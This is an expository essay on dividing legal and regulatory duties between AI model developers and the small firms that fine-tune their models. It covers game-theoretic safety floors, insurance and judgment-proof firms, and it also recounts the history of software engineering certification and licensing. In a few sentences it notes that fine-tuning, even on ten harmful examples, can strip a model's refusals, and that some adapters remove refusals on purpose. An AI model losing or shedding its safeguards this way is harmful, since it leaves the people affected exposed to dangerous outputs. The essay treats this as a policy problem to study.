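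When it is unclear who is at fault, the blame may fall on someone who could have done little to prevent the harm. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI, such as a faked kidnapping. Each participant divided the fault among the victim, the company running the AI system, its user and the system itself, and 36% gave some of it to the system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. Some of the system's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where the system had received blame, depending on the method of calculation. That range is too wide to establish how common this is, but the company did not reliably take on the system's share.

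Nguyen and colleagues left out a separate model developer, partly because two companies can agree by contract on how to share the risk. That is plausible for their example, Microsoft and OpenAI, but a twelve-person firm will probably have to accept whatever terms the developer offers.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests dividing liability among the contributors to a harm, based on the American rules for cleaning up polluted sites. Each contributor would be liable for its share and would have to provide the evidence to dispute it. This would encourage companies to keep good records, and the applicant wouldn't have to work out what went wrong inside the chain. But it would favour developers over small adapters, since a firm that has never seen the original training data would struggle to prove that the fault lay there.

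### Firms that cannot pay

Even a perfect division of liability has little effect on a firm with few assets. Suppose the twelve-person firm owns $200,000 and its tool has a 1% chance of causing $5 million of harm. The expected harm is $50,000, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $2,000. Spending $10,000 to remove the risk would not be worth it to the firm, even though doing so would prevent five times as much expected harm.

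Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, because a court's judgment against it can't be collected in full. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the idea to companies that sell AI-based legal services, many of which are young and have limited funds. Many adapters are likely to be judgment-proof too, and developers would be as well if the disaster were large enough.

One remedy is joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole sum from any party that is partly at fault, including the richest. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with a loss of $100,000, in which the victim is 1% at fault, a wealthy company 1% and a poorer one 98%. The victim can collect the remaining $99,000 from the wealthy company. This protects victims, but it would make a developer liable for its customers' mistakes. The developer might respond by checking its customers more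 carefully, or by turning small ones away.

Another remedy is compulsory insurance. If insurers charge careless firms more, those firms pay for their risk in advance, in instalments they can afford. The insurance has to be compulsory because a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes gains little by insuring against it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence from environmental law that firms behave differently when they can't pay for the harm they cause, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. For AI, insurers would need to tell safe products from unsafe ones, but adapted models are hard to test, so their prices would be unreliable.

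A regulator can also require a minimum level of safety before anything goes wrong, an approach that does not depend on anyone's ability to pay for harm afterwards. But a weak requirement applied to the wrong party can reduce safety.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to study this problem. They start from an earlier game, *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), in which a developer and one or more adapters improve a model and share the revenue, and add a regulator. In the simplest version there is one adapter, and safety is a single number. The game runs as follows:

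1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the adapter or both.
2. The two companies agree what share of the revenue, δ, the developer will receive.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level of β₀, or stays out of the market.
4. The adapter brings it to a final level of β₁, which can't be lower than β₀, or stays out.
5. They sell the product and divide the revenue. If either has stayed out, both get nothing.

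Their payoffs, which the paper calls utilities, are:

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Adapter: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how much safety costs each company. The costs are quadratic, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the two companies split the revenue evenly. Without regulation, each company improves safety until a little more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so the final product has a safety level of 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875.

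Suppose the regulator then requires the adapter to reach 0.49 and asks nothing of the developer. The developer knows that the adapter can't sell the product below 0.49 and can still make a small profit by doing all the work. The developer therefore invests nothing, and its payoff rises to 0.245. The adapter's payoff falls to 0.0049, and the product is slightly less safe than without the rule.

The table compares this with other floors, keeping the revenue split even. The paper works through the first and last rows, and the others follow from its formulas.

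| Floors | Developer's contribution | Adapter's contribution | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 on the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 1 on the adapter | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the adapter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

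The paper's own proof for the floor of 0.49 differs slightly because the companies can renegotiate their revenue shares after the regulator announces the floor, and they choose the split that maximizes their combined payoff. The developer takes 351/400 of the revenue, about 88%, and still contributes 0.245, while the adapter's payoff drops to zero. The final safety level is 0.49 in both cases.

A lower floor causes a larger loss than 0.01. With an even split, the developer gains by investing nothing at any floor between 0.375 and 0.50. A floor just above 0.375 would therefore make the product about a quarter less safe than no floor.

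Floors on both companies work much better, doubling the safety level and raising each company's payoff to 0.25. The companies don't reach this level by themselves because each pays the full cost of its own care but gets only half of the revenue that care produces, like the firm that wouldn't pay $6,000 for a test. They could promise each other to do more, but the adapter moves last and would profit from breaking its promise, so they need the regulation to make both promises believable.

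The table also shows that rules for adapters don't always backfire. A floor of 1 on the adapter alone produces the same safety as floors on both companies. But it leaves the adapter with no profit, so any unexpected cost would drive it out of the market. The rules backfire when the floor is lower than the safety level the companies would have reached without it.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor of this kind exists however the companies divide revenue, as long as both get a share and costs are squared as above. They also simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares in a version where the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Floors also backfired in that version, mostly when they were just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the adapter.

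### Do the assumptions hold?

In the game, customers pay more for a safer product. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that might embarrass the company using it, but less so for the applicant-ranking tool, because the employer pays and the applicant suffers the harm. If safety earned the developer nothing, it would not invest in safety, so a rule for adapters could not make it invest less. The risk that such a rule will backfire is therefore greatest where the market already rewards safety.

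*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a rival analysis, finds that a floor on either side never reduces safety in the game it studies. In that game, one developer supplies several competing adapters. The developer invests before negotiating its fee, so it can charge more for a safer model. Competition generally pushes adapters to invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit, while the developer may invest too little because every adapter benefits from its work and the developer recovers only part of the value.

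The two games differ in how adapters respond to a less safe model. In Tsoy's, an adapter raises the model's safety to whatever level is most profitable, so it does more when the developer does less. A floor below that level changes nothing. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, an adapter without a binding floor adds the same amount whatever the developer has done, so the final level depends heavily on the developer. Which is more realistic depends on the adapter's skills. A large company with its own safety team might add what the developer left out, but the twelve-person firm probably wouldn't notice that anything was missing.

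Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and, like Laufer and colleagues, assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the floor. Both games also assume that an adapter can only make a model safer, although the fine-tuning experiments showed that adapters can make a model much less safe without meaning to.

Suppose the first game is changed so that only half of the developer's safety work survives adaptation. Final safety is then β₀/2 plus whatever the adapter adds. Without regulation, the developer now invests only 0.125, because half of its effort is lost, and final safety is about 0.31. A floor of 0.30 on the adapter still makes the developer stop investing. But the range of floors that reduce safety is narrower, and the largest possible reduction is about a tenth instead of a quarter. If nothing survived adaptation, the developer would invest nothing with or without a rule, so a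 floor on the adapter couldn't reduce safety.

The good result also becomes less attractive. With floors of 0.5 and 1, the adapter would have to contribute 0.75, which would cost it more than it earns. To keep the adapter in the market, the developer would have to invest about 0.59, more than the law requires. Safety still reaches 1, but the adapter's payoff falls from about 0.09 to zero. Milder floors on both companies could still benefit both, as long as some of the developer's work survives.

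The most important change is to the rule for developers. In the original game, safety never goes down, so a floor of 0.5 on the developer guarantees that the finished product is at least that safe. Once adaptation can reduce safety, a test of the original model guarantees nothing about the product, and someone has to test again after adaptation. The adapter also has to know about any damage, because an adapter who wrongly believes that the model's refusals are intact will add too little safety, even if safety is profitable.

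Some adapters remove a model's refusals on purpose because their customers want a model without them. No minimum requirement on the developer can prevent this once the weights are public. A rule to address it would have to apply to the adapters themselves or to the sites that host their models.

### Developers, uses or roles

The argument for placing duties mainly on developers is largely practical. There are few of them, they have money and expertise, and a regulator can watch them closely. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, so it helps to regulate companies that an agency can inspect. But they also warn that rules become less precise the further they are from the use. A model writes fraudulent emails with the same ability it uses to write honest advertisements, so a developer can't remove one without damaging the other.

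Others would mainly regulate how models are used. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that "AI safety is not a model property" because the harm in an output depends on its context. They also cite Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, who wants governments to regulate applications instead of the underlying technology. This approach suits the hiring tool, because nobody can tell whether a model ranks warehouse managers fairly without knowing the job, the applicants and how the employer uses the ranking. It works less well when the same answer is dangerous almost anywhere, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. It also gives most of the work to the parties that are hardest to supervise and often least able to do that work. A weak version of this approach is the kind of rule that backfires in the game.

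BSA takes a position between these two, arguing that responsibilities should fit a company's role. It compares this to privacy law, which gives different duties to the company that decides how to use personal data and the one that processes the data on its behalf. In an earlier article, BSA (2025) argued that any extra duties for companies that change a model should be proportionate to the change and the risk it introduces, and that these companies should tell the next one in the chain what they changed.

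BSA's members have an interest in keeping their own obligations small, but the principle is sensible, and under it the firm in version A wouldn't have to explain weights it has never seen. However, the principle doesn't specify how demanding each duty should be. In the backfiring game, floors of 0.49 and 1 both put the duty on the adapter, but their results are very different. Making duties proportional to the size of the change could also mislead, because a very small change can introduce a large risk. Ten harmful examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

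The most detailed proposal, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), compares three options for the EU and the UK: regulating adapters directly, making developers guard against risky adaptations, and relying on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

Direct regulation would let an authority act against a dangerous adaptation without waiting for the developer. But it would cover a great many people, and small firms would struggle most with the cost of complying. Some would leave the market, and others might ignore the rules because they didn't expect anyone to check.

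Rules for developers would apply to far fewer companies than rules for those who adapt models. A developer could have to test how its model behaves after likely modifications, screen customers who want to fine-tune it, or leave a safety margin for later changes. Many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models, and even a developer that hosts its own model can't foresee every adaptation. Such rules could also encourage developers to forbid useful changes or monitor their customers too closely. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do the training it was not allowed to do itself.

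Guidance and liability law would burden adapters least, but many would ignore the guidance, and victims who sued would struggle to prove what went wrong. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend that governments publish guidance now and make any safety rules for developers cover the risks of later modification. Governments should then watch for harm from adapted models and regulate some adapters if the other measures prove insufficient. In early 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of such harm "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because harm is hard to trace to a modification.

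They also sketch a test for which adapters to regulate. It would cover only people who modify an already regulated model, and only if they knowingly and significantly weaken its safeguards or there are other reasons to believe the change creates an unacceptable risk. Those reasons could include a warning from the developer, a large increase in dangerous abilities, or the use of a great deal of computing power. Adapters who meet the test would have to register and show that the modified model is still acceptably safe.

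This would leave most small firms alone and catch people who deliberately remove a model's refusals, at least if they can be found. It would probably miss a well-meaning fine-tuner who weakens refusals without knowing it. It also wouldn't do much about the hiring tool, since unfair rankings come from neither weakened safeguards nor dangerous new abilities.

For these cases, a more useful idea in their proposed guidance is that developers should supply or recommend tests for modified models. A fine-tuner could rerun the developer's safety test after training. The developer can provide that test with the least work, because it only has to write one for everyone. The firm would still need its own test, such as one that compares the tool's scores for pairs of applications that are identical except for a career break. Only the firm and the employers who buy its tool know enough about the job to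 write that test.

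## Did programming become a profession after 1968?

In October 1968, more than fifty people from eleven countries met for five days at Garmisch, in the Bavarian Alps, to discuss why large computer programs so often went wrong. NATO's science committee had invited them from computer manufacturers, universities and organisations that used computers. Naur and Randell's *Software Engineering* (1969), the record of the conference, consists largely of the participants' own words and leaves their disagreements unresolved.

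Some of them spoke of a "software crisis". They meant that big projects ran late, cost more than planned and did less than the seller had promised, while people wanted computers to monitor hospital patients and control air traffic. They often cited OS/360, IBM's operating system, which had cost more than $50 million a year to prepare. IBM intended a single release to correct 1,074 errors, though one of its employees pointed out that many were trivial. Other participants thought "crisis" was too strong a word. Ken Kolence, from a software company, said that payroll and sorting programs worked well and only large systems were in serious difficulty. Douglas Ross of MIT answered that healthy arms and legs don't help someone having a heart attack.

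Randell (1996), in *The 1968/69 NATO Software Engineering Reports*, credits the conference's title to Fritz Bauer, the German computer scientist who chaired it. Hardly anyone had used the term "software engineering" before. The organisers chose it to be provocative, because it implied that software makers should work from theory and established practice, as other engineers did, but did not yet do so. In a comment accompanying an online copy of Simpson's *Masterpiece Engineering* (1969), Randell recalled that everyone at Garmisch accepted that the term "expressed a need rather than a reality". At a second conference in Rome a year later, some people already talked as if the subject existed.

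The participants also argued about who should be responsible for a system after a customer changed it. Jim Babcock, who ran a company that rented out computer time, wanted manufacturers to stay responsible for the parts the customer had not touched. Manfred Paul, from a computing centre in Munich, replied that nobody could easily tell which parts a change had affected. Bernard Galler of the University of Michigan worried that manufacturers would use this as an excuse to disclaim responsibility for the whole system after any change. Naur thought this was normal, since most warranties lapse when the customer tampers with the product. The European manufacturers' association had already announced that no manufacturer would take responsibility for customers' modifications. The problem is harder with fine-tuning, because its changes to a model can't be read the way changed lines of code can.

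### The marks of a profession

Participants at Garmisch also asked whether the industry could find enough software engineers without formally educating them in the subject. Ross said it could not. Employers were already hiring people without that education, and for the most part they still can.

People usually recognise a profession by its agreed body of knowledge, accredited training, control over who may enter, code of conduct, discipline by fellow members and duty to the public. In established branches of American engineering, these features support one another. *The Emergence of Software Engineering Professionalism* explains that the specialist engineering societies are the members of ABET, which accredits degrees, and that each society binds its own members to a code of ethics. So the same societies influence both what students learn and how engineers are expected to behave.

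Software acquired something under every heading, but usually late and without much force:

| Mark | What software acquired | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Body of knowledge | A guide from the IEEE Computer Society, finished in 2004 | The support of the other large society, which left the project in 2000 |
| Accredited training | Accredited computer science degrees from the mid-1980s, and software engineering degrees from the early 2000s | A rule that programmers must have such a degree |
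| Control of entry | Voluntary examinations from 1962 | Power to keep out people who hadn't passed, except in the few places that require a licence |
| Code of conduct | A joint code from the two largest societies in the late 1990s | Authority over people who don't belong to either society |
| Discipline by peers | Societies that can expel a member | Any way to stop an expelled member from programming |
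| Duty to the public | A promise in the code | A body that can enforce the promise on every programmer |

This checklist is crude, and even law and medicine don't fit such lists neatly. But it does show what programmers never gained: power over colleagues who chose not to take part. In a survey from the late 1960s, only 13% of data-processing staff belonged to any professional society. The US Civil Service Commission decided in 1967 that programmers were technicians, not professionals.

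### A certificate for data processors

The first serious attempt to control quality through an examination began six years before the Garmisch conference, during a severe shortage of staff. An industry report in 1967 counted about 100,000 programmers in the United States and an immediate need for 50,000 more. Employers and manufacturers did much of the training themselves. IBM alone taught programming to 100,000 people in 1966, at a cost of $90 million to $100 million. Private schools also opened, and many admitted any adult who had a high school diploma and could pay the fees.

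In 1962, an association of almost 16,000 data-processing workers in the United States and Canada announced a Certificate in Data Processing. The association, soon renamed the Data Processing Management Association, had grown out of accountancy and hoped to copy the model of the certified public accountant. Candidates needed three years' experience and good character. The association also required certain college courses, but it waived this requirement until after the 1965 examinations.

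In the first year, 1,048 people took the examination and 687 passed. Almost 7,000 had taken it by the end of 1965. A few employers showed interest in the certificate. The insurers State Farm and Prudential officially recognised it, and the city of Milwaukee used it to set pay grades.

Then the association began to enforce the course requirements. Candidates had to have studied mathematics, English, accounting, statistics and data processing at college level, along with eight more subjects from a list of seventeen. Applications fell by more than 85%. The association relented, and applications for the 1968 examination recovered to almost 3,000. In the following years they stayed at around 2,700 while the industry grew rapidly. In 1970 the association tried again, announcing that candidates would need a bachelor's degree from 1972. The head of its West Tennessee chapter complained that he and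 about a third of his members no longer qualified.

Even at its most successful, the scheme reached few people. It had 7,000 candidates up to 1965, equal to about 7% of the number of programmers working in the United States in 1967. The share of programmers who held a certificate must have been smaller, because about a third of the first candidates failed and some of the others were operators or managers.

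Most employers never came to value the certificate. Critics complained that the examination tested candidates' familiarity with data processing, not their ability to program. Fred Gruenberger, a computing specialist, said at a meeting in 1975 that if he had to choose between two people from the same school, he would hire the one who seemed brighter, even if only the other had the certificate. The association's own certification council failed to pass a resolution requiring its officials to hold the certificate.

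### Later attempts

In the 1970s, eight societies founded the Institute for Certification of Computer Professionals, which took over the certificate. EDP Analyzer (1976), a newsletter for managers of computer departments, listed this among the signs of progress since 1968, but granted that readers might at first think nothing significant had happened. The institute brought rival societies together, but several had little enthusiasm for certification, and their disagreements continued inside it. The institute didn't persuade employers to routinely require the certificate for hiring.

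In January 1994 the two largest computing societies made a fresh start. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which had strong roots in universities, and the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' organisation, formed a joint committee to set standards for the professional practice of software engineering. The committee recommended that the societies agree on definitions, a body of knowledge, ethical standards and curricula. This was in effect a plan to produce the marks of a profession that software engineering lacked, one at a time.

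The Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge came out of this effort. It divides the subject into areas, such as requirements, design, testing and maintenance, and directs readers to the literature on each. About 500 reviewers from some 40 countries commented on an early version. The ACM withdrew in 2000 because it thought the work had become too closely tied to plans for licensing software engineers, which it opposed. The IEEE Computer Society finished the guide in 2004 and has revised it since.

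The society also used this material in an examination for its Certified Software Development Professional credential, which it introduced in the early 2000s for experienced people. Candidates needed a degree and about 9,000 hours of experience, a standard much like the one that had driven candidates away from the older certificate. The society stopped offering the credential at the end of 2014. Programmers could work without it, and those who already had a good job had little reason to sit an examination.

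### Why programmers never gained control of entry

Historians offer several overlapping explanations. *Dijkstra's Crisis* (2010) describes Nathan Ensmenger's claims about the impact of the 1968 conference as the broadest so far. Ensmenger emphasises the role of employers most. Managers liked the idea of disciplined, loyal professional staff, but they expected people with a recognised qualification to change jobs more easily and ask for higher pay. A society that wanted employers' support therefore had to show that its members did better work, and neither university degrees nor the certificate convinced them. The ACM's model curriculum of 1968 recommended more mathematics and algorithms, while many businesses wanted people who could deliver a payroll system on time.

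The labour shortage gave experienced programmers a reason to want barriers to entry, but it also made those barriers impossible to maintain. An employer that insisted on the certificate in 1967 would have had to leave most of its programming jobs empty. The shortage also drew people with almost nothing in common into programming. *Software as Labor Process* mentions both former theoretical physicists and "Cosmo Girls", the readers whom *Cosmopolitan* magazine had urged to become programmers. A single entry requirement would have shut out many people who were already doing the job, as the Tennessee chapter discovered.

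Rivalry between the ACM and the data processing managers made matters worse. The ACM modelled the programmer on the research scientist, while the managers looked to the accountant as their model. From 1965 the ACM required a four-year degree for full membership. In 1966 its council considered warning employers against relying on examinations like the one the managers offered. It also objected to the word "professional" in connection with the managers' certificate, and the managers removed the word.

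Another explanation is that nobody agreed on what a programmer should know. The historian Michael Mahoney described software engineers as borrowing models from science, engineering, industry and the older professions while still working out what their own field was. Shapiro (1997), in *Splitting the Difference*, traces the difficulty to software itself. A method designed for one kind of problem helps a lot with that kind and little with others, while a more general method helps a little with all of them. Shapiro argues that software specialists, who kept looking for a single best method, needed to combine several and accept trade-offs. If good practice depends this much on the circumstances, an exam for all programmers has to be general, which is what employers disliked about the certificate.

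The lack of an agreed science can't be the whole reason. Doctors obtained licensing laws in the nineteenth century, when many of their treatments were useless. Rivalry isn't enough of an explanation either, because employers had doubts about the degrees and the certificate separately. Employers' indifference fits the numbers best. People applied for the certificate while it was easy to get, and most stopped as soon as it required a course of study. This suggests they didn't expect it to improve their pay or prospects by much.

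The Garmisch conference probably mattered less to the campaign for a profession than its fame suggests. The campaign was well under way before the conference, and most of the reasons it failed were already visible. *Crisis, What Crisis* (Haigh, 2010) observes that the conference and the software crisis are more firmly established in professional historians' work than in software engineers' own accounts of their past.

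### How software improved anyway

If untrained and uncertified programmers were the main cause of bad software, the failure to create a profession should have been disastrous. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), Tony Hoare argues that no disaster came. Hoare, an Oxford computer scientist, had spent much of his career on mathematical methods for proving programs correct, and he admitted that the industry's software had become reliable with hardly any use of them. He cited an analysis of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only about ten of them, most of which involved wrong doses of radiation in cancer treatment. The figure excludes deaths that nobody traced to a computer, but it is far below what the pessimists had predicted.

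Hoare gives most of the credit to ordinary company practice:

- At each stage of a project, designers had to convince experienced colleagues that their work was sound before the project could continue.
- Teams planned tests before writing the program and made them as severe as possible. When a program failed, a good team looked for the fault in its own methods as well as in the code.
- Manufacturers went on correcting errors in products that customers were already using.
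- When many people were changing a large system, a central site combined their changes, often overnight, and ran a standard set of tests. If the new version failed, everyone kept using the old one.

The last practice is called regression testing. The tests include every test that has caught an error, because later changes tend to bring old errors back. Hoare mentions reports that such tests ran less than 30% of a system's code. But they protect a system from careless programmers without anyone having to check their qualifications.

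Companies also did some of what a profession does for its members. They trained programmers, set standards and moved those who kept failing their tests to easier work. These controls applied to all the programmers a company employed, whether or not they belonged to a professional society. But they stopped applying when a programmer left, and they protected the public only as far as the company's interests or its customers required.

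Education still played a part. Hoare thought modern practice owed a great deal to theoretical research that had taken around twenty years to reach industry, and he wanted more teaching for newcomers and experienced staff. However, the blog post *Four Traditions Revisited* (2026) calls several formal techniques, including statistical models for predicting errors, signs of "engineering envy" and says most practitioners have not adopted them.

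Reuse helped too. At Garmisch, Doug McIlroy of Bell Labs proposed that specialised producers should supply standard software components, so that programmers wouldn't have to write everything themselves. An industry selling finished programs to many customers did not yet exist. In *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, Randell judged that this industry had been very successful, but that some large systems built for a single customer still suffered from the problems of 1968. One likely reason is that a one-off system has fewer users to find its errors than a widely sold program, which has thousands.

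Michael Jackson, a software engineering researcher, takes a less favourable view. He writes in *Engineering and Software Engineering* that the reliable development of dependable systems, especially critical ones, "is not a solved problem". He blames failures in software development for many deaths and huge economic losses, and thinks that most arise from causes other than coding errors. A program can meet its specification exactly and still be wrong for the hospital that uses it. This may explain part of the gap between Jackson's judgement and the figure of ten deaths, which includes only deaths caused by software errors. Hellige (2006) reports a similar split among software specialists, some of whom see steady progress since 1968 and others a chain of failed approaches.

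Shapiro takes a position between them. The complaints of the 1990s were much the same as those of the 1960s, but failures had generally become rarer and less serious, even though programs had grown enormously. That improvement happened without restrictions on who could work as a programmer, but it doesn't prove that a profession would have added nothing, since there is no country where programming was a profession to compare with.

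### Programmers then and adapters now

The programmer shortage of the 1960s has a parallel in AI, where people can start adapting models much faster than anyone could train or examine those people. A customer who needs a hiring tool is unlikely to wait for a certified supplier. The success of a voluntary certificate for fine-tuners would depend, like that of the 1962 certificate, on whether employers and customers would pay more for someone who had it. It would also need an agreed syllabus. Researchers still disagree about why harmless training data weakens a model's refusals, so an examiner could ask candidates how to test for the damage but not how to predict it.

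Many adapters lack the reviewers available to the companies that made software more reliable. In the 1960s computers were so expensive that most programmers worked for large organisations, where managers and experienced colleagues could review their work. The twelve-person firm with the applicant-ranking tool has nobody to sit on a review committee. Its product also resembles the one-off systems that continued to cause trouble, even though it starts from a model with millions of users. Programmers who reuse a component unchanged benefit from all the testing that others have done, but fine-tuning changes the component, so the earlier test results may no longer apply.

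Errors in hiring software are also harder to notice. When a payroll program fails, employees complain that their pay is wrong, but a rejected applicant has no reason to report a fault. Hoare observed that error rates in industry fall dramatically once producers, rather than customers, have to pay for the errors, but in hiring much of the loss falls on applicants.

Today's developers have one advantage over the manufacturers of 1968, who couldn't see what customers did to a system on their own premises. A developer that hosts fine-tuning could automatically run a regression test on every modified model and withhold any that no longer refused harmful requests, even if the customer knew nothing about safety. For a downloaded model, the fine-tuner would have to choose to run the test.

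## Why are most software engineers still unlicensed?

Programmers could ignore the voluntary certificates of the 1960s because they could work without them. An occupational licence should be harder to ignore, since practising without one is illegal. Engineers in other fields have had such licences for more than a century. Since the late 1990s, Texas and several Canadian provinces have tried to extend them to software engineers.

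### How an engineering licence works

In the United States, each state licenses its own professional engineers, or PEs. *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* (Luna, 2020) traces the first law to Wyoming in 1907, where people with no engineering background had been filing for mining permits. Disasters prompted some of the later laws. California began to regulate civil engineering after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928 and killed an estimated 400 people. Texas created its licensing board in 1937, after an explosion at a school in New London killed nearly 300 students and teachers, according to a history by the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. Forty states already licensed at least some engineers by then, so the explosion explains when Texas passed its law better than where the idea came from.

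Knight and Leveson's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002) sets out the model law that the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) promotes to the states. A candidate needs:

1. a four-year degree from an accredited engineering programme;
2. a pass in an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, which most candidates take in their last year of study;
3. four years of acceptable experience;
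4. a pass in a second exam, on the principles and practice of engineering;
5. written recommendations from other professional engineers.

An engineering licence allows its holder to offer services directly to the public and to sign designs for roads, buildings and other works that a state agency must approve. Only the person who signs needs a licence, however many others worked on the design. That person accepts legal liability, and the state can fine them or withdraw the licence if they take on work beyond their competence. Most states don't limit the licence to one branch of engineering, so the holder has to judge which work they are competent to do.

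Most engineers never need a licence, because nearly all states exempt people who work for a company or the federal government. Texas added its exemption for employees of private industry in 1965, mainly because industry found the original rule too restrictive. The share of engineers with a licence therefore depends on how often their field requires a licensed engineer's signature. In 2001, the share was about 40% in civil engineering and 10% in electrical engineering.

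### Texas opens the licence to software

In June 1998 the Texas board recognised software engineering as a discipline it could license. No exam in the subject existed, so the board accepted experience instead. *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers* (Wittliff, 2012) reports that the board licensed Don Bagert as the country's first professional engineer (PE) in software engineering, and more than 60 others by experience. After the board closed this route in 2006, software engineers who wanted a licence had to pass an exam in another discipline. When it announced a new exam, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which prepares the exams for all the states, said that this had "effectively cut off the path" for them.

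Universities seemed likely to face bigger changes than programmers. Getting a Texas licence was extremely difficult with a degree from a department that wasn't accredited in the relevant field, so a university that wanted its students to be able to get one would have to submit its courses to outside evaluators. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, by two Rice professors, describes their fear that these evaluators would discourage new kinds of course and that software engineering would split from the rest of computer science.

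Four years later the professors found that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about a licence or accreditation, and graduates at Texas software companies told them much the same. The only change they reported at Rice was that their software engineering course had been renamed "software construction". They were describing only one university and had been sceptical of licensing from the start, but their account is more credible because they admitted that the harm they had predicted had not happened.

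### The argument over licensing

The Texas board asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help define what its software exam should test. The request divided the two societies. In May 1999, the ACM's council voted to oppose licensing as premature and ineffective, and a year later the ACM left the societies' joint project.

An ACM panel had asked the Texas board why it wanted to license software engineers, and the board said it was to protect public safety. According to *Not Now, Not Like This*, which explains the council's vote, the panel then considered whether any test could show that a person would never write a dangerous program, and concluded that nobody knew how to devise one. Structural engineers can check a design against a building code, but there were no "building codes for programs". If the ACM helped write an exam anyway, people might believe the problem had been solved.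 White and Simons's *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (2002) adds that the public would take a licence as an authoritative statement that its holder could produce reliable software.

Some council members also suspected the engineering bodies' motives. Traditional engineering was attracting fewer people than software, and bodies that depended on fees from licensing and accreditation could see programmers as a source of growth. The panel was divided. Some members thought licensing was inevitable and that the ACM should help do it well, and some hoped the process would make the field mature faster.

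A second ACM group, chaired by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, looked at software on which lives depend. Its members included an expert on certifying aircraft software, a vice-president of a company that made implanted medical devices, and Helen Nissenbaum, the philosopher who wrote about the problem of many hands. The group met the engineering examiners, safety regulators and people who supported licensing, and unanimously rejected it.

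Several of their objections concern the exams. The fundamentals exam covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and a student who learned all of this would have little time left for computer science. A discipline needed at least 100 accredited departments teaching it to get its own version of the exam's afternoon paper, and Knight and Leveson knew of no accredited undergraduate programme in software engineering in the country. The examiners used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had gone to court over subjective marking. They typically took three years to update an exam. A test of minimal competence would show little about whether someone could build a safe system, but a harder test would exclude too many people during a shortage.

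The group's most damaging objection was that almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software worked for a company or a government, and so was exempt from licensing no matter how good the exam was. Knight and Leveson also warned that licensed programmers might face malpractice suits, and suggested alternatives such as independent inspection of the software itself.

David Parnas, a software researcher who held a Canadian engineering licence, argued for licensing because customers usually can't tell whether a self-proclaimed expert is competent, and bad software can do them a great deal of harm. He concluded that somebody must be able to check practitioners' knowledge and stop negligent ones from working. He compared this to medicine, where a licence doesn't promise the best treatment but makes it very unlikely that a doctor is completely unqualified. He thought most of the well-known software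 failures happened because programmers neglected simple, widely accepted design principles, which many had never heard of and others knew but lacked the discipline to apply.

Parnas and the ACM were partly arguing about different things. The ACM rejected licensing because no exam could guarantee safe software, but no medical exam guarantees safe treatment either. Parnas wanted only to exclude people who lacked basic knowledge. Whether that would help depends on how many serious failures come from such ignorance and get past reviews and tests, which Hoare mostly credited for reliable software. Neither side had figures for this. Parnas also admitted that existing licences didn't yet provide the protection he wanted. Ontario had licensed about 300 software specialists by 2002, but most had trained in related branches of engineering and few had studied computer science.

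In the United States, NSPE, the IEEE Computer Society and IEEE-USA, which represents the IEEE's American members, joined the Texas board in supporting a licence. Thornton (2012), in *Professional Licensure for Software Engineers*, compares the licence to a driving licence, which shows that someone has met a minimum standard but not how far they exceed it. Thornton expected state boards to ignore the developer of a crossword app and concentrate on work such as control software for a nuclear plant. Wittliff, then NSPE's president, named aircraft, banking systems and medical equipment as other examples.

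But Wittliff also made clear that the supporters did not intend to change the exemption for industry. This was probably a sensible concession, because companies that employed software engineers had resisted licensing. It meant that most of the people who write software for aircraft and medical equipment could still work without a licence, as Knight and Leveson had found.

### The national exam

NCEES would develop a new exam only if ten state boards asked for it. To persuade them, supporters pointed to a survey in which three in five respondents thought that software engineers should have a licence if their work affected public safety. NSPE's *Alliance Builds Support for Software Engineering PE Exam* (2009) reports that the IEEE Computer Society sent the survey to 3,500 members and received 781 replies. Of the respondents, 16% were already PEs, which suggests that people with an interest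 in licensing were more likely to answer. Some of those who favoured licensing for software engineers in general may also have had no plans to take the eight-hour exam themselves.

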